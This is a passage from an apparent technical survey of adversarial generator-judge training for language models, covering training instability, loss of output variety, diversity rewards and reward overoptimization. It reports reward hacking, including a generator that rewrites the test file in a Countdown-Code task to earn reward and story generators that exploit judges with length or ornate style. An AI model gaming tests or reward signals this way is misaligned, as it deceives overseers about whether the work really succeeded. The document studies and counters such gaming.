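Separate learning rates for the two models, a common suggestion, don't help in the $xy$ game because the spiral's growth depends only on the product of the two rates. Rates of 0.02 and 0.5 make it grow as fast as 0.1 for both. A faster judge helps if it has a definite best response to each generator. For example, subtracting $y^2/2$ from $xy$ discourages large penalties and makes the judge's best response $y = x$. If the judge learns fast enough to stay there, the generator's loss becomes $x^2/2$, which ordinary gradient descent can reduce to zero. But learning that fast can make a real judge too strong. Ye and colleagues report a single rate of $10^{-6}$ for joint training, so GAD's results don't test this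 remedy.

RAL and VARL use update gates, which pause the judge's training when its accuracy is too high. All the runs described so far had the gate, so we can't tell from them how much it contributed. GAD has no gate, and its students improved even though the judge was right about 89% of the time on pairs of texts, which are easier to classify correctly than single texts. One possible reason is that RAL and VARL use a probability as the reward, which is squeezed towards zero when the judge is confident, while GAD uses a score with no lower limit. A gate may matter more when the reward is a probability.

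Another option is to decouple the updates by training one model for several steps while the other stays fixed. In the $xy$ game, ten steps of 0.1 for one player followed by ten for the other have the same effect as single alternating steps of 1.0. The path remains bounded, but the distance now varies between 1 and 1.41. With turns of 25 steps, the distance soon grows roughly fourfold every round. Decoupling therefore works only if the turns are short enough. This fits the experience with SeqGAN, where the judge's scores became misleading after too many updates of the generator alone.

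PasoDoble directly compares joint and decoupled training on mathematics. Its question writer also supplies the answers, using passages from a large collection of mathematical texts. The question writer receives a higher reward when the solver gets fewer questions right, but no reward if the solver's success rate is 20% or less, because the supplied answers to such questions are usually wrong. In the joint version, both models update at every step. In the decoupled version, the question writer trains for several steps while the solver is frozen, and then the solver trains on the questions stored during those steps while the question writer is frozen.

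| Models | Joint updates | Decoupled updates | Question writer always frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 12.1% | 9.9% | 9.1% |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 22.6% | 23.1% | 21.6% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 26.8% | 26.4% | 24.0% |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 38.3% | 39.6% | 36.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 33.8% | 32.4% | 32.7% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 51.2% | 50.3% | 46.8% |

The figures are the solver's average accuracy on six benchmarks. Joint updates gave higher accuracy than decoupled ones for four of the six models, and averaged about half a point higher across all six. Zhang and colleagues found that the decoupled version had steadier rewards, but concluded that instability was not a major problem at this scale. Freezing the question writer from the start lowered accuracy for every model, by 2.4 points on average. In these tests, the solver benefited from an opponent that kept learning,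 but not from steadier rewards. Using separate models for the two roles also gave higher accuracy than using one model for both (38.3% against 35.1%), whereas shared weights had a small advantage in RARO. PasoDoble differs from a story contest, though, because its question writer sets problems instead of judging prose, and its answers can be compared as a check.

Replay has the best direct evidence. Removing it lowered RARO's score on mathematics by about 6 percentage points, and adding it to GAD raised the score on chat replies by 1 to 2 points. The judge was also steadier with replay in both cases. However, the two buffers differ greatly in length, and neither experiment used stories.

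Researchers can use weight averaging in two ways. They can average the generator's weights over the run and use the result only as the finished model, which removes the circling in the alternating $xy$ game. Or they can have an averaged judge give the rewards during training, as RAL does on its hardest task. This makes the rewards smoother but delays the judge's response, and in the $xy$ game a delay makes the path spiral outwards. RAL combines the averaged judge with replay, so the benefit of averaging alone is unclear. Some of the convergence proofs also require choosing at random among all earlier versions, and for networks, averaging the weights is not equivalent to that.

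A pool of past opponents extends replay to both sides. The generator can compete with its own earlier texts, as in SAL, where removing the memory of earlier sentences made the output worse. It can also face earlier versions of the judge. If the current judge no longer detects dream endings, a version from 200 steps ago may still penalize them, which would keep the generator from gaining reward by bringing them back. But old judges take a lot of storage and compute, and they may penalize improvements that were absent from their training data. GAD, RARO and RAL keep one current judge or a slowly updated copy of it, so their results don't show whether a pool of old judges would help enough to justify these drawbacks.

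## Loss of variety in the generator's output

A training run can converge without oscillating and still produce a generator that writes almost the same story every time. A small but consistent preference in the judge is enough to cause this.

### A judge that prefers one kind of story

Suppose half of the generator's stories about the library book end with the librarian forgiving the woman (kind A) and half leave the matter open (kind B). The judge picks A over B in 60% of comparisons and chooses at random between two stories of the same kind. If $p$ is A's share of the output, the expected win rates against the generator's own stories are

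$$a_A = 0.5\,p + 0.6\,(1-p) = 0.6 - 0.1p, \qquad a_B = 0.4\,p + 0.5\,(1-p) = 0.5 - 0.1p$$

Both rates fall as A becomes more common, because every story is then compared with A stories more often. The gap between them stays at 0.10 for every mixture, so training always favours A. Nash learning would not help here, because the equilibrium of this game is to write only A.

The weight $\beta$ of the KL penalty determines how far training shifts the generator's output toward A. By the formula for the best policy, training multiplies the odds of A over B by $e^{0.10/\beta}$. With $\beta$ at 0.1, this factor is 2.7, and A's share rises from 50% to about 73%. With $\beta$ at 0.01, it is about 22,000, and A makes up more than 99.99% of the output. GRPO increases the shift because it divides by the standard deviation of the win rates. In a round robin of eight stories, chance alone makes that standard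 deviation about 0.19, so a gap of 0.10 becomes about 0.5. A's share at a $\beta$ of 0.1 would then be roughly 99% instead of 73%.

There would be little sign of this loss in the training log. The average win rate stays at 50%, as it always does when a generator competes with itself. The KL divergence can't exceed log 2, or 0.69, which is its value when the generator has entirely stopped producing one of two equally common kinds of output, so it never climbs as it would in a diverging run.

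Researchers disagree about whether to treat this as a failure of the penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to the goal of maximizing expected reward. The KL penalty only counteracts that goal, and balancing the two takes careful tuning. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, also regard collapse as the natural result of optimizing the penalized objective correctly. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) contains a proof that the penalty prevents collapse, because every option the starting model can produce keeps a probability above zero. Kind B keeps a probability above zero in the example too, but with $\beta$ at 0.01 only about one story in 22,000 is of that kind.

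The starting model's tendencies also carry over. If it already writes A 90% of the time, the same judge and a $\beta$ of 0.1 raise the share to 96%. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) describes an extreme case called preference collapse, in which a starting model that almost never gives one of two answers still leaves it out after training, even if a minority of people prefer it. How much a collapse matters depends on what the 60% represents. Losing B matters little if every reader finds A slightly better, but if four readers in ten always prefer B, the generator no longer writes the answer they prefer.

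A generator that rewards itself can collapse in the same way. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward*, trained models on open-ended writing with the models' own confidence as the reward. The models drifted towards high-probability text with less variety and content, as the simplified analysis of self-rewarding predicts. To counter this, the researchers rewarded a text for how much more information a specialist model gains on it than a general model does, and corrected the reward according to the text's probability.

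### How a judge of origin restores balance

A co-trained judge that learns to tell reference texts from generated ones works against the collapse. Suppose the reference authors write A and B equally often, but the generator now writes 80% A and 20% B. The ideal judge's score is the references' share of a kind divided by the sum of both shares:

$$D^*(A) = \frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.8} \approx 0.38, \qquad D^*(B) = \frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.2} \approx 0.71$$

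B now earns the higher reward, so the generator writes more of it. The difference disappears when the generator writes each 50% of the time, and it reverses if B becomes too common. A frozen preference judge doesn't correct the balance this way, because its scores don't depend on how often the generator has already written a story.

The correction depends on how well the judge can tell the two kinds apart. If the judge mistakes one kind for the other in 30% of cases, but otherwise scores as well as it can, the average scores are 0.48 for A and 0.53 for B, so the gap shrinks from 0.33 to 0.05. A judge that can't tell them apart at all, perhaps because its scores depend only on sentence style, gives both the same average score and does nothing to restore variety.

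With too few references, the correction can go in the wrong direction. Even if authors in general write both kinds equally often, a sample of ten stories will be split 7 to 3 or more unevenly about a third of the time, and the judge will push the generator towards that split. Many data sets, including those in the experiments with poems and grant abstracts, also have only one reference for each prompt. The judge can then learn that forgiving librarians are too common overall, but not how much human stories for one prompt differ.

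A judge that scores one generated text at a time can't detect that other outputs tell the same story. It can lower the score of an overused kind of text only after it has been trained on recent examples, and by then the generator may have switched to another narrow kind. Each version of the generator could therefore lack variety even if the outputs from the whole training run look balanced when taken together.

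### The experiment with biomedical abstracts

Bou and colleagues compared a frozen judge with a co-trained one on a task where loss of variety is easy to see. The generator, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, always received the same prompt, which asked for a plausible research paper abstract but gave no title or field, so it could learn what to write about only through the reward. The references were 5,000 medical and biomedical abstracts of 200 to 350 words, nearly all from 2024 to 2026. Both runs lasted 2,000 steps.

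| | Frozen judge | Co-trained judge |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Qwen3, 14 billion parameters |
| What it reads | A generated abstract and a random real one | One abstract |
| Information about the field | The instructions name it | Only the training examples |
| Reward | 1 if it takes the generated abstract for the real one, otherwise 0 | Its probability that the abstract is real |
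| Variety by the end | Far lower than at the start | About the same as at the start |
| Field of the abstracts | Mostly not biomedical | Almost all biomedical |

The reward rose steadily against the frozen judge while the output narrowed. At the end, 125 of 128 abstracts were about the effects of microplastics on Pacific oysters, a subject in environmental toxicology. Bou and colleagues say the wording differed, but the two abstracts they print, which both earned the full reward, open with almost the same sentence. Both describe 28 days of exposure and oysters with an average shell length of 57.2 millimetres, though the doses and some of the measurements differ. Haiku had the information that the real abstracts were biomedical but still picked the oyster ones, and nothing in its task made a repeated theme less convincing.

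With the co-trained judge, variety fell at first and then recovered. The reward and the judge's accuracy followed a sawtooth pattern. This judge also read one abstract at a time, so reading abstracts singly doesn't always prevent a judge from correcting a loss of variety. The judge was larger than the generator and had thousands of references, which probably helped.

The result fits the theory well, but it doesn't isolate co-training as the cause, because the two runs also differ in the judge's model, whether the judge compares texts, and the form of the reward. Testing a frozen copy of the Qwen judge, or a co-trained judge with a reward of 0 or 1, would help separate these explanations. The test also used only one prompt, which gave no topic and so left the generator unusually free to repeat itself. In the grant experiment, the title fixed the subject of each abstract.

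### What to measure

Variety within a prompt is how much a generator's stories differ when it writes several for the same request. Variety across prompts is low when the same habits, such as a favourite name or type of ending, recur whatever the request. A generator can lack one kind of variety and not the other. If every prompt has a different topic, the stories will differ in topic even if they all end in forgiveness, and an average over all prompts may hide the repetition. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) cites work by Hamilton and Mimno that traces the recurring names, settings and professions in machine-written stories to preference data rather than to pretraining texts. A generator trained against a judge that learned from such preferences could pick up the same habits.

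Variety in wording is also separate from variety in content. On NoveltyBench, a test that asks a model the same question several times, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave an average of 5.28 answers with distinct content before training. According to *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, this average fell to 2.08 after ordinary GRPO. The measure of distinct four-word sequences barely changed, from 93.9% to 92.8%, so the generator was producing the same few answers in different words.

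| Measure | How it works | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct word sequences | Counts sequences that don't repeat | The same plot in new words |
| Embedding distance | Turns each text into a list of numbers and averages the distances between them | Which feature differs, such as tone or plot |
| Distinct answers | A classifier groups texts with the same content | Differences within a group |
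| Coverage | Counts how many genres, tones or styles appear | Anything outside the chosen categories |
| Effective number of kinds | Counts kinds, giving rare ones little weight | Anything outside the chosen categories |

The effective number of kinds is the exponential of the entropy of their shares, $\exp(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i)$. It is 2 when A and B are equally common, 1.8 when A has 73% and almost exactly 1 when A has 99.99%.

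### Similarity between models

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked more than 70 language models 100 open-ended questions, mostly taken from real conversations, and collected 50 answers to each question from each model. They measured the similarity between answers by comparing their embeddings, with a score of 1 meaning that two embeddings point in the same direction. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same question had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. In their best-known example, 25 models wrote metaphors about time, and most compared it to a river.

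These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how similar good answers to one question would normally be. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed answers from 43 of the models. Pairs of answers to unrelated questions had a median similarity of about 0.11, but pairs that answered the same question with different ideas reached 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20% and 32% of these same-question pairs exceeded 0.8, depending on how the researchers identified the ideas. Two answers could therefore count as nearly identical even if one compared time to a river and the other compared it to a thief.

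The criticism does not explain all of the effect. In the original study, 61% of pairs exceeded 0.8 even with a sampling method meant to increase variety, two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that 90% of the original models' metaphors compared time to a river, as did 80.5% of those they collected from 15 newer models. But people have made this comparison since antiquity, and neither study includes human answers. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some online but gave up because they suspected that most came from language models.

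Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026), in *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, measured embedding distances among short stories written for the same Reddit prompt. Stories by an 8-billion-parameter Llama model were on average 42% as far apart as human ones. This is a rough comparison because it compares a single model with many human writers.

Researchers can try to regain variety by drawing stories from several generators, but this may add little if the generators were trained against similar judges.

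### Rewards for variety

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes inverse probability scaling, which changes the objective by dividing the reward for each outcome by how often the generator produces it. Training then settles where each outcome's share of the output is proportional to its reward. In the example with two kinds of story, kind A would make up about 55% of the output. For real stories, someone has to decide which texts count as the same outcome, since almost every full text is unique.

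*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* introduced DARLING, which uses a trained classifier to identify which of the generator's texts for each prompt have the same content. A text's diversity is the share of the other texts for that prompt that differ from it in content, and its reward is the judge's score multiplied by its diversity.

Suppose the generator writes three versions of the story with the dimes, which the judge scores 0.9 each, and one story with the dentist's office, which scores 0.6. Each dimes story differs from only one of the other three stories, so its diversity is 1/3 and its reward is 0.3. The dentist story differs from all three others, so its reward stays at 0.6. DARLING doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the advantages are −0.075 for each dimes story and +0.225 for the dentist story. Without the diversity factor, they would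 be +0.075 and −0.225. The risk is that a unique story scoring only 0.4 would still get a higher reward than each dimes story, despite their scores of 0.9.

The researchers trained two Llama models on 10,000 requests from chat users. They compared DARLING with GRPO and, for the smaller model, with DivPO, which applies DPO to the most varied of the good texts and the least varied of the bad ones. Win rates are for creative-writing requests, as judged by GPT-4o.

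| | Distinct answers, 8 billion | Win rate, 8 billion | Distinct answers, 70 billion | Win rate, 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.28 | 7.1% | 2.95 | 17.7% |
| GRPO | 2.08 | 61.1% | 2.31 | 89.7% |
| DivPO | 4.34 | 54.4% | – | – |
| DARLING | 5.49 | 68.8% | 4.26 | 91.2% |

DivPO kept more variety than GRPO but lost some quality, while DARLING improved both variety and quality. On a separate set of hard requests, the smaller DARLING model scored 31.1% and the GRPO model 33.9%, a difference within the margin of error. When trained with GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the smaller DARLING model gave only 3.35 distinct answers.

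The choice of diversity measure affected what the generator learned. When the researchers rewarded unusual four-word sequences instead of distinct content, the writing scores were about as good, but the number of distinct answers fell to 3.59. On mathematics problems, the generator earned this reward by switching languages or commenting on how hard the problem was.

Solati Dehkordi and Lampos designed a reward for short stories. Their method, DivLM, first continues pretraining on novels and stories, then applies GRPO to groups of ten stories per prompt. A language model labels each story with one of nine genres, three tones and three styles. A story gets a higher reward if its labels are not overrepresented in the group and if its names don't appear in the other stories. It receives this bonus only if it meets at least two of three basic requirements: following the prompt, reaching an ending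 and containing no comments about the task.

The average group of ten Llama stories covered 1.9 of the nine genres before training and 3.4 afterwards. The embedding distance rose from 42% to 76% of the human level, although the reward did not include it. When the researchers rewarded embedding distance directly, it rose slightly further, but the stories became less varied in style than before training. Rewarding distance alone can therefore reduce variety that readers would notice.

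The same researchers reran Diversified DPO, which Chung and colleagues proposed in 2025 for creative writing. The method gives extra weight to preferred texts that differ from others for the same prompt. It produced the largest embedding distance of the published methods compared, but only 1.7% of its stories reached an ending, down from 72.6% before training. Human evaluators rated sets of five stories from 1 to 5, giving Diversified DPO 1.8 for quality and 3.0 for diversity, and DivLM 4.0 and 3.9. Diversified DPO scored lower on diversity despite its large embedding distance, evidently because the evaluators gave little credit for variety among broken stories.

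The developers of a competing method ran that comparison on their own data, so unsuitable settings may explain part of the failure. The comparison also doesn't show that DivLM gained variety without making its stories worse. The evaluators did not rate the original model's stories, and the automatic checks cover basic requirements such as coherence, not whether a story is worth reading.

*Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (2026) reports the closest test of a judge that compares texts in pairs. It combines a reward based on these comparisons with a reward for varied content within a group. In role-play, the output lost variety more slowly than under GRPO.

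Changing the prompt requires fewer resources than any of these methods. Schaeffer and colleagues asked models in six ways for metaphors on twelve topics. When the models were told to write as a poet known for startling imagery, the most common idea's share of the classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance. The researchers did not check whether the metaphors were good.

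## Texts that exploit the judge

In reward hacking, the judge's score rises while the quality of the stories stays the same or falls. The score only estimates what readers like, and training raises it whether or not readers would like the stories more. This is a case of Goodhart's law, under which a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Reward hacking differs from loss of variety, in which the generator may still repeat a good story.

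Part of the gap is random. Suppose a judge's score is a story's true quality plus an independent error that averages zero, and both follow a normal distribution. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show that the expected quality is then

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{quality} \mid \text{score}] = \mu + (\text{score} - \mu)\,\frac{\text{Var}(\text{quality})}{\text{Var}(\text{quality}) + \text{Var}(\text{error})}$$

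where $\mu$ is the average quality. If quality and error vary equally, a story that scores 2 points above average is only 1 point better than average. The score exaggerates the gain, but a higher score still means a better story. For quality to fall, something else has to go wrong, and the likeliest cause is that the generator has moved to texts unlike those the judge learned from. Longer replies may be better throughout the judge's training data, for example, so the judge keeps rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

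### The rise and fall of true quality

Gao and colleagues needed more measurements than they could afford to collect from people, so they used a judge with 6 billion parameters in place of human readers. This large judge labelled 100,000 pairs of replies to instructions, and they trained smaller judges, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. In each run, they then trained a GPT-3 model against one frozen small judge. The small judge's scores for the model's replies kept rising, while the large judge's scores rose at first and then fell.

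If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, this curve fits the stand-in's score under reinforcement learning:

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the early gain and $\beta$ sets the later decline. Quality peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. With illustrative values of 1 for $\alpha$ and 0.5 for $\beta$, the peak is at a KL divergence of about 7.4, with a gain of 1.36, and quality returns to its starting level at about 55. Larger judges had a smaller $\beta$ and about the same $\alpha$. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.4 moves the peak to a divergence of about 20 and raises the gain to 1.79.

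Judges trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Four passes through the same data didn't help, but four times as much new data did. A KL penalty worked like stopping early. It kept the generator closer to its starting point but did not raise quality at any given distance from it. Gao and colleagues warn that this last result may depend on their settings.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same curve to methods that train directly on preferences, such as DPO, without a separate judge. It used GPT-4's verdicts to measure quality. Correcting for length did not prevent the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

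Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how far a given amount of preference data can take a generator. In their model, the gain in true quality is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of quality among possible texts, $K$ the permitted KL divergence, $M$ the number of comparisons and $p$ the share of texts that suit a given prompt. If $p$ is one half, 1,000 comparisons support a gain of at most 3.7$\sigma$ and a million support 5.3$\sigma$. A thousand times as much data therefore raises the limit by only about 40%, and letting the generator move further than the data supports brings no benefit and risks a decline. In tests with a 70-billion-parameter stand-in for readers and judges of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, a curve of this form explained 97% to 99% of the variation. The prompts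 came from chat users and included code and mathematics.

### Exploits in writing

Judges that are language models have the same weakness. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained generators against judges with 1.7 billion parameters and had a much larger model, gpt-oss-120b, score the results. Every generator eventually earned very high rewards from its own judge, but the larger model's scores fell to a very low level when that judge answered without reasoning first. The scores peaked higher and fell less when the judge reasoned before answering.

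The simplest exploit is writing longer texts, which the student in the GAD experiments learned to do when its judge was frozen. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *RLAC* when they trained models to write short biographies against ArmoRM, a frozen judge that gives each text one score. Their 4-billion-parameter model increased its factual claims per biography from 16.5 to 23.2, although the instructions still asked for four sentences. The share of correct claims barely changed, from 61.0% to 62.6%, and for an 8-billion-parameter model it fell from 69.6% to 65.4%. ArmoRM was unreliable rather than useless, since training against it did improve accuracy in eight-sentence biographies.

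Ornate style is the best-documented exploit in fiction. When Damani and colleagues trained their story generator against the frozen judge alone, more than half of its stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of the human ones. About 30% were overwritten or too descriptive, a fault almost absent from their other generators' stories. GPT-5.5 assigned these labels to 200 stories. An ominous tone isn't necessarily a fault, but the large difference from human stories suggests that the judge overrates it. GPT-5.5 also gave this generator the highest win rate, slightly above VARL's, so a second language model may fail to expose an exploit because it can favor the same features as the first.

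Headings, bold type and generated notes that praise the story could also raise its score. Damani and colleagues list formatting among the surface cues a judge may rely on, but the cue they observed in practice was length. They did not measure the effect of formatting or self-praise. A program can remove formatting and self-praise before the judge scores the story, but it can't remove an ominous tone.

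Exploits differ from judge to judge. *Which Loopholes Get Found* (2026) tries to predict which known exploits a generator will learn from a particular judge. Researchers could then reject a vulnerable judge before using computing time on training.

### The case for retraining the judge

A frozen judge makes the same mistake every time. If the judge keeps training, a successful exploit becomes common in the generator's output, and the judge can learn from these examples to give such texts lower scores.

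Damani and colleagues tested this with a version of the Countdown-Code arithmetic task that is easy to cheat. The generator returns both its solution and the file of tests that the training program runs on it, so it can earn the reward by rewriting the tests. With the program's reward alone, it cheated in more than 96% of cases. A KL penalty did not help at either strength they tried, perhaps because a doctored file reuses most of the original's tokens and so keeps the generator close to the starting model. With VARL, which also rewards answers for resembling the reference solutions, the generator cheated in 1% of cases, and the share of problems it really solved rose from 20% to 60%.

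In the VARL run, cheating began around step 30, then dropped back to almost nothing. Damani and colleagues think that the judge learned to recognise doctored tests once they became common. A calculation for an ideal judge supports this. About 10% of the reference solutions also cheated, so if the generator cheats 96% of the time, the ideal judge gives a cheating answer a score of 0.10/(0.10 + 0.96), or 0.09, and an honest one 0.90/(0.90 + 0.04), or 0.96. By the same formula, the judge should stop favouring honest answers once the generator's cheating rate falls to 10%, the same as the references. The measured rate was 1%, lower than the formula predicts.

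A judge can easily learn to detect doctored tests, because the cheating is obvious and most references don't contain it. In a story contest, the judge may only replace one surface cue with another. Once the judge has learned to mark down ominous stories, the generator can switch to wistful ones, which the judge must then learn to mark down too. If the judge isn't also trained on old examples, it may forget the earlier cue, and the generator can cycle back to ominous stories.

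Retraining can also correct only faults that the source of the labels reveals. If 30% of the human stories and 30% of the generated ones end with a forced reconciliation, penalising such endings doesn't help a judge tell the two groups apart, however tired readers are of them. A judge trained to make this distinction can also give a good story a low score for not looking human, as happens when the generator writes better endings than the human writers.

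Preference labels avoid this problem, but readers have to supply new ones as the generator changes. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit by assuming that researchers replace the judge $k$ times at equal distances, each time with fresh labels, and that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same. True quality then rises by

$$\beta\, d \log k$$

With the illustrative values above, using four judges instead of one would raise the gain at the old peak from 1.36 to 3.24. The paper does not test this formula and expects it to fail when $k$ is large. The formula also leaves $\alpha$ unchanged, so retraining would not remove the random part of the judge's error.

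### RLAC and the outside validator

RLAC makes the judge prove its case. The judge reads a generated text and names one specific flaw, such as a claim that is probably false, and an outside validator checks it. If the flaw is real, the judge earns 1 and the generator 0. Otherwise the generator earns 1 and the judge 0. If $R$ is 1 when text $y$ passes the check $c$ that the judge has chosen, the two play for

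$$\max_{\text{generator}}\ \min_{\text{judge}}\ \mathbb{E}\big[R(x, y, c)\big]$$

A biography with 30 claims, one of them false, would score 97% if the reward were the share of correct claims. In RLAC it scores 0 whenever the judge finds the false one. An objection counts only if the validator confirms it, so the judge earns no reward for objecting to a text's style.

Wu and colleagues trained on biographies of 120 people and tested on 50 others. A validator compared claims with Wikipedia. They trained both models with DPO. The table gives results for an 8-billion-parameter generator writing eight-sentence biographies.

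| Training | Correct claims | False claims | Share correct | Claims checked in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 12.0 | 65.3% | – |
| Against ArmoRM | 23.3 | 8.9 | 72.3% | 0 |
| With every claim checked | 25.1 | 3.8 | 86.7% | 438,949 |
| RLAC | 24.3 | 3.0 | 88.9% | 76,800 |

RLAC was slightly more accurate than checking everything and needed about a sixth of the checks. The validator was essential. When Wu and colleagues replaced its answers with random ones, training lowered a 4-billion-parameter generator's score from 61.9% to 60.7%.

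Freezing RLAC's judge gives a more direct test of co-training. The 4-billion-parameter generator scored slightly higher against a frozen judge (82.5%) than against one that kept learning (81.7%), but it exploited the frozen judge by saying less. It made 17.8 correct claims per biography, down from 19.6 before training, while the generator with the co-trained judge made 21.6.

For programming, the judge proposes a test case meant to make the code fail. The share of a frozen judge's proposals that exposed real errors fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds, while a co-trained judge stayed above 39%. The generator trained with the frozen judge solved 92.1% of the 164 problems in the HumanEval benchmark, and the one trained with the co-trained judge solved 93.3%, a difference of two problems. Co-training kept the judge useful for longer, but its benefit to the finished generator was small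 here.

Wu and colleagues expect RLAC to work for stories too, but they have not tried it. A validator, whether a careful reader or a program, could confirm some flaws in fiction, such as a fine that is fourteen hundred dollars on the first page and nine hundred on the last. But neither could verify that an ending is dull. If a language model judges that instead, the generator and the critic can both exploit its errors.

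### EvoRubrics and changing criteria

In *EvoRubrics* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026), one model writes several answers to each question, and the trained judge writes several lists of weighted criteria for marking them. A third, frozen model, DeepSeek-V3.2, decides whether each answer meets each criterion. An answer's reward is its average mark across the lists.

The reward for a list has four equally weighted parts:

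- **Discrimination**: the standard deviation of the marks it gives to the different answers.
- **Diversity**: how much its criteria differ from one another in meaning.
- **Alignment**: how closely it resembles a ready-made list for the same question.
- **Constructiveness**: how much an answer improves, according to the ready-made list, after the generator revises it with the new criteria.

Rewarding criteria that separate stories keeps the criteria demanding. If every story has an ending, the criterion "has an ending" doesn't separate them and earns no reward. But "mentions a dentist" would separate the library stories just as well as a criterion about their quality, so the ready-made lists are needed to keep the criteria sensible.

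Ding and colleagues trained on 4,000 medical questions from HealthBench and also tried a version without the ready-made lists. The table shows results for a 4-billion-parameter model. The medical columns give the percentage of available points. MT-Bench rates chat replies from 1 to 10, and FollowBench gives the percentage of instructions the model followed completely.

| Training | HealthBench | RaR-Medicine | MT-Bench | FollowBench |
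|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 56.0 | 7.82 | 47.8 |
| Fixed ready-made criteria | 27.8 | 42.2 | 6.04 | 32.5 |
| EvoRubrics | 36.6 | 60.5 | 7.74 | 53.9 |
| EvoRubrics without ready-made criteria | 34.0 | 41.7 | 6.55 | 34.5 |

The version without ready-made criteria was effective only on the benchmark it trained for, although Ding and colleagues conclude more broadly that it remains effective. It scored well below the untrained model on the other three benchmarks, as one would expect if the generator had learned to satisfy the criteria instead of giving better answers. Fixed criteria caused similar losses, and the best results came from criteria that changed but stayed close to a trusted list. Ding and colleagues ran each experiment once and used DeepSeek-V3.2 to mark answers in both training and evaluation.

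This method could be applied to fiction, since an editor could write a list of criteria for a story prompt in advance, but marking stories against the list is hard. It is easy to decide whether a reply recommends calling an ambulance, but deciding whether "the ending follows from the characters" requires a judgment that a generator can learn to exploit.

### VARL and human likeness

VARL multiplies the result of a check, 1 or 0, by the co-trained judge's probability $D$ that a human wrote the text. Adding the two numbers instead would weaken the protection against cheating. Suppose a doctored Countdown answer passes the check with a $D$ of 0.05, and an honest wrong answer fails with a $D$ of 0.9. Adding gives rewards of 1.05 and 0.9, so the doctored answer scores higher than the honest one and gets more than half the 1.9 that an honest correct answer with a $D$ of 0.9 would get. Multiplying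 gives 0.05 and 0, and the same correct answer would get 0.9, eighteen times the doctored answer's reward. In the experiments, adding did much worse than multiplying on Countdown, but about equally well at fixing program bugs.

On bug fixing, VARL raised the share of correct repairs from 50% to 65% and kept the changes about as small as those human programmers made. With the check alone, the generator rewrote programs from scratch, despite instructions not to. Here the judge of origin rewards small repairs, which users want because they are easier to review. Its benefit in fiction is less certain, because resembling existing stories doesn't by itself make a story better.

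Running a program's tests shows whether a repair works, but VARL checks stories with a language model, which can be wrong. The story generator must satisfy two imperfect judges at once. Although an exploit that both judges miss would survive, this does block some exploits. The overwritten stories that the frozen judge had encouraged almost disappeared with VARL, because human authors rarely write that way.

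### Adversarially trained reward models

Researchers can also look for exploits before training the generator. In adversarial training of a reward model, a second model writes bad texts intended to score highly, and researchers retrain the judge on the ones it misjudged, with corrected labels. The generator then trains against the judge after its most obvious weaknesses have been removed. The contest over Chinese greetings worked similarly.

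As in that contest, the corrected labels must come from a trusted source. For longer fiction, readers would have to supply them, which is slow, but they would need to read only the disputed stories.

### Critics that help the generator

A critic can also work with the generator instead of against it. In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) reward a critic for advice that the generator can use. The critic writes four criticisms of the same draft, and the generator revises the draft once for each. A frozen model with 120 billion parameters then reads the request, draft, criticism and revision, and gives a score from 1 to 10 based on whether the criticism found a real weakness, whether the generator followed it and whether that aspect improved.

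GRPO trains the critic on these scores. DPO then trains the generator to prefer its better revisions over its original drafts, so that it learns to write them without help. The two steps alternate for three rounds. Unlike an adversarial critic, this critic gets no reward when the generator fails, and it gets little reward for vague praise, which gives the generator nothing to change.

With 8-billion-parameter models as both generator and critic, the generator's score on WritingBench rose from 72.3 to 76.7 when the critic kept adapting. It reached 76.0 with a critic that was fixed after its own training, and 75.4 with an untrained critic of 120 billion parameters. In a blind test on 50 requests, three students preferred the generator trained with the fixed critic in 42 cases and the original generator in 3. When they compared the generators trained with the adapting and fixed critics, they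 preferred the first in 36 cases and the second in 5.

Before training the generator, Kim and colleagues also tested whether the critic's advice improved revisions. Revisions gained 2.78 points with the trained critic's advice, 0.97 with no criticism, and 0.55 with criticism of a different text. Larger untrained critics wrote advice that looked better on its own but produced little extra improvement on average.

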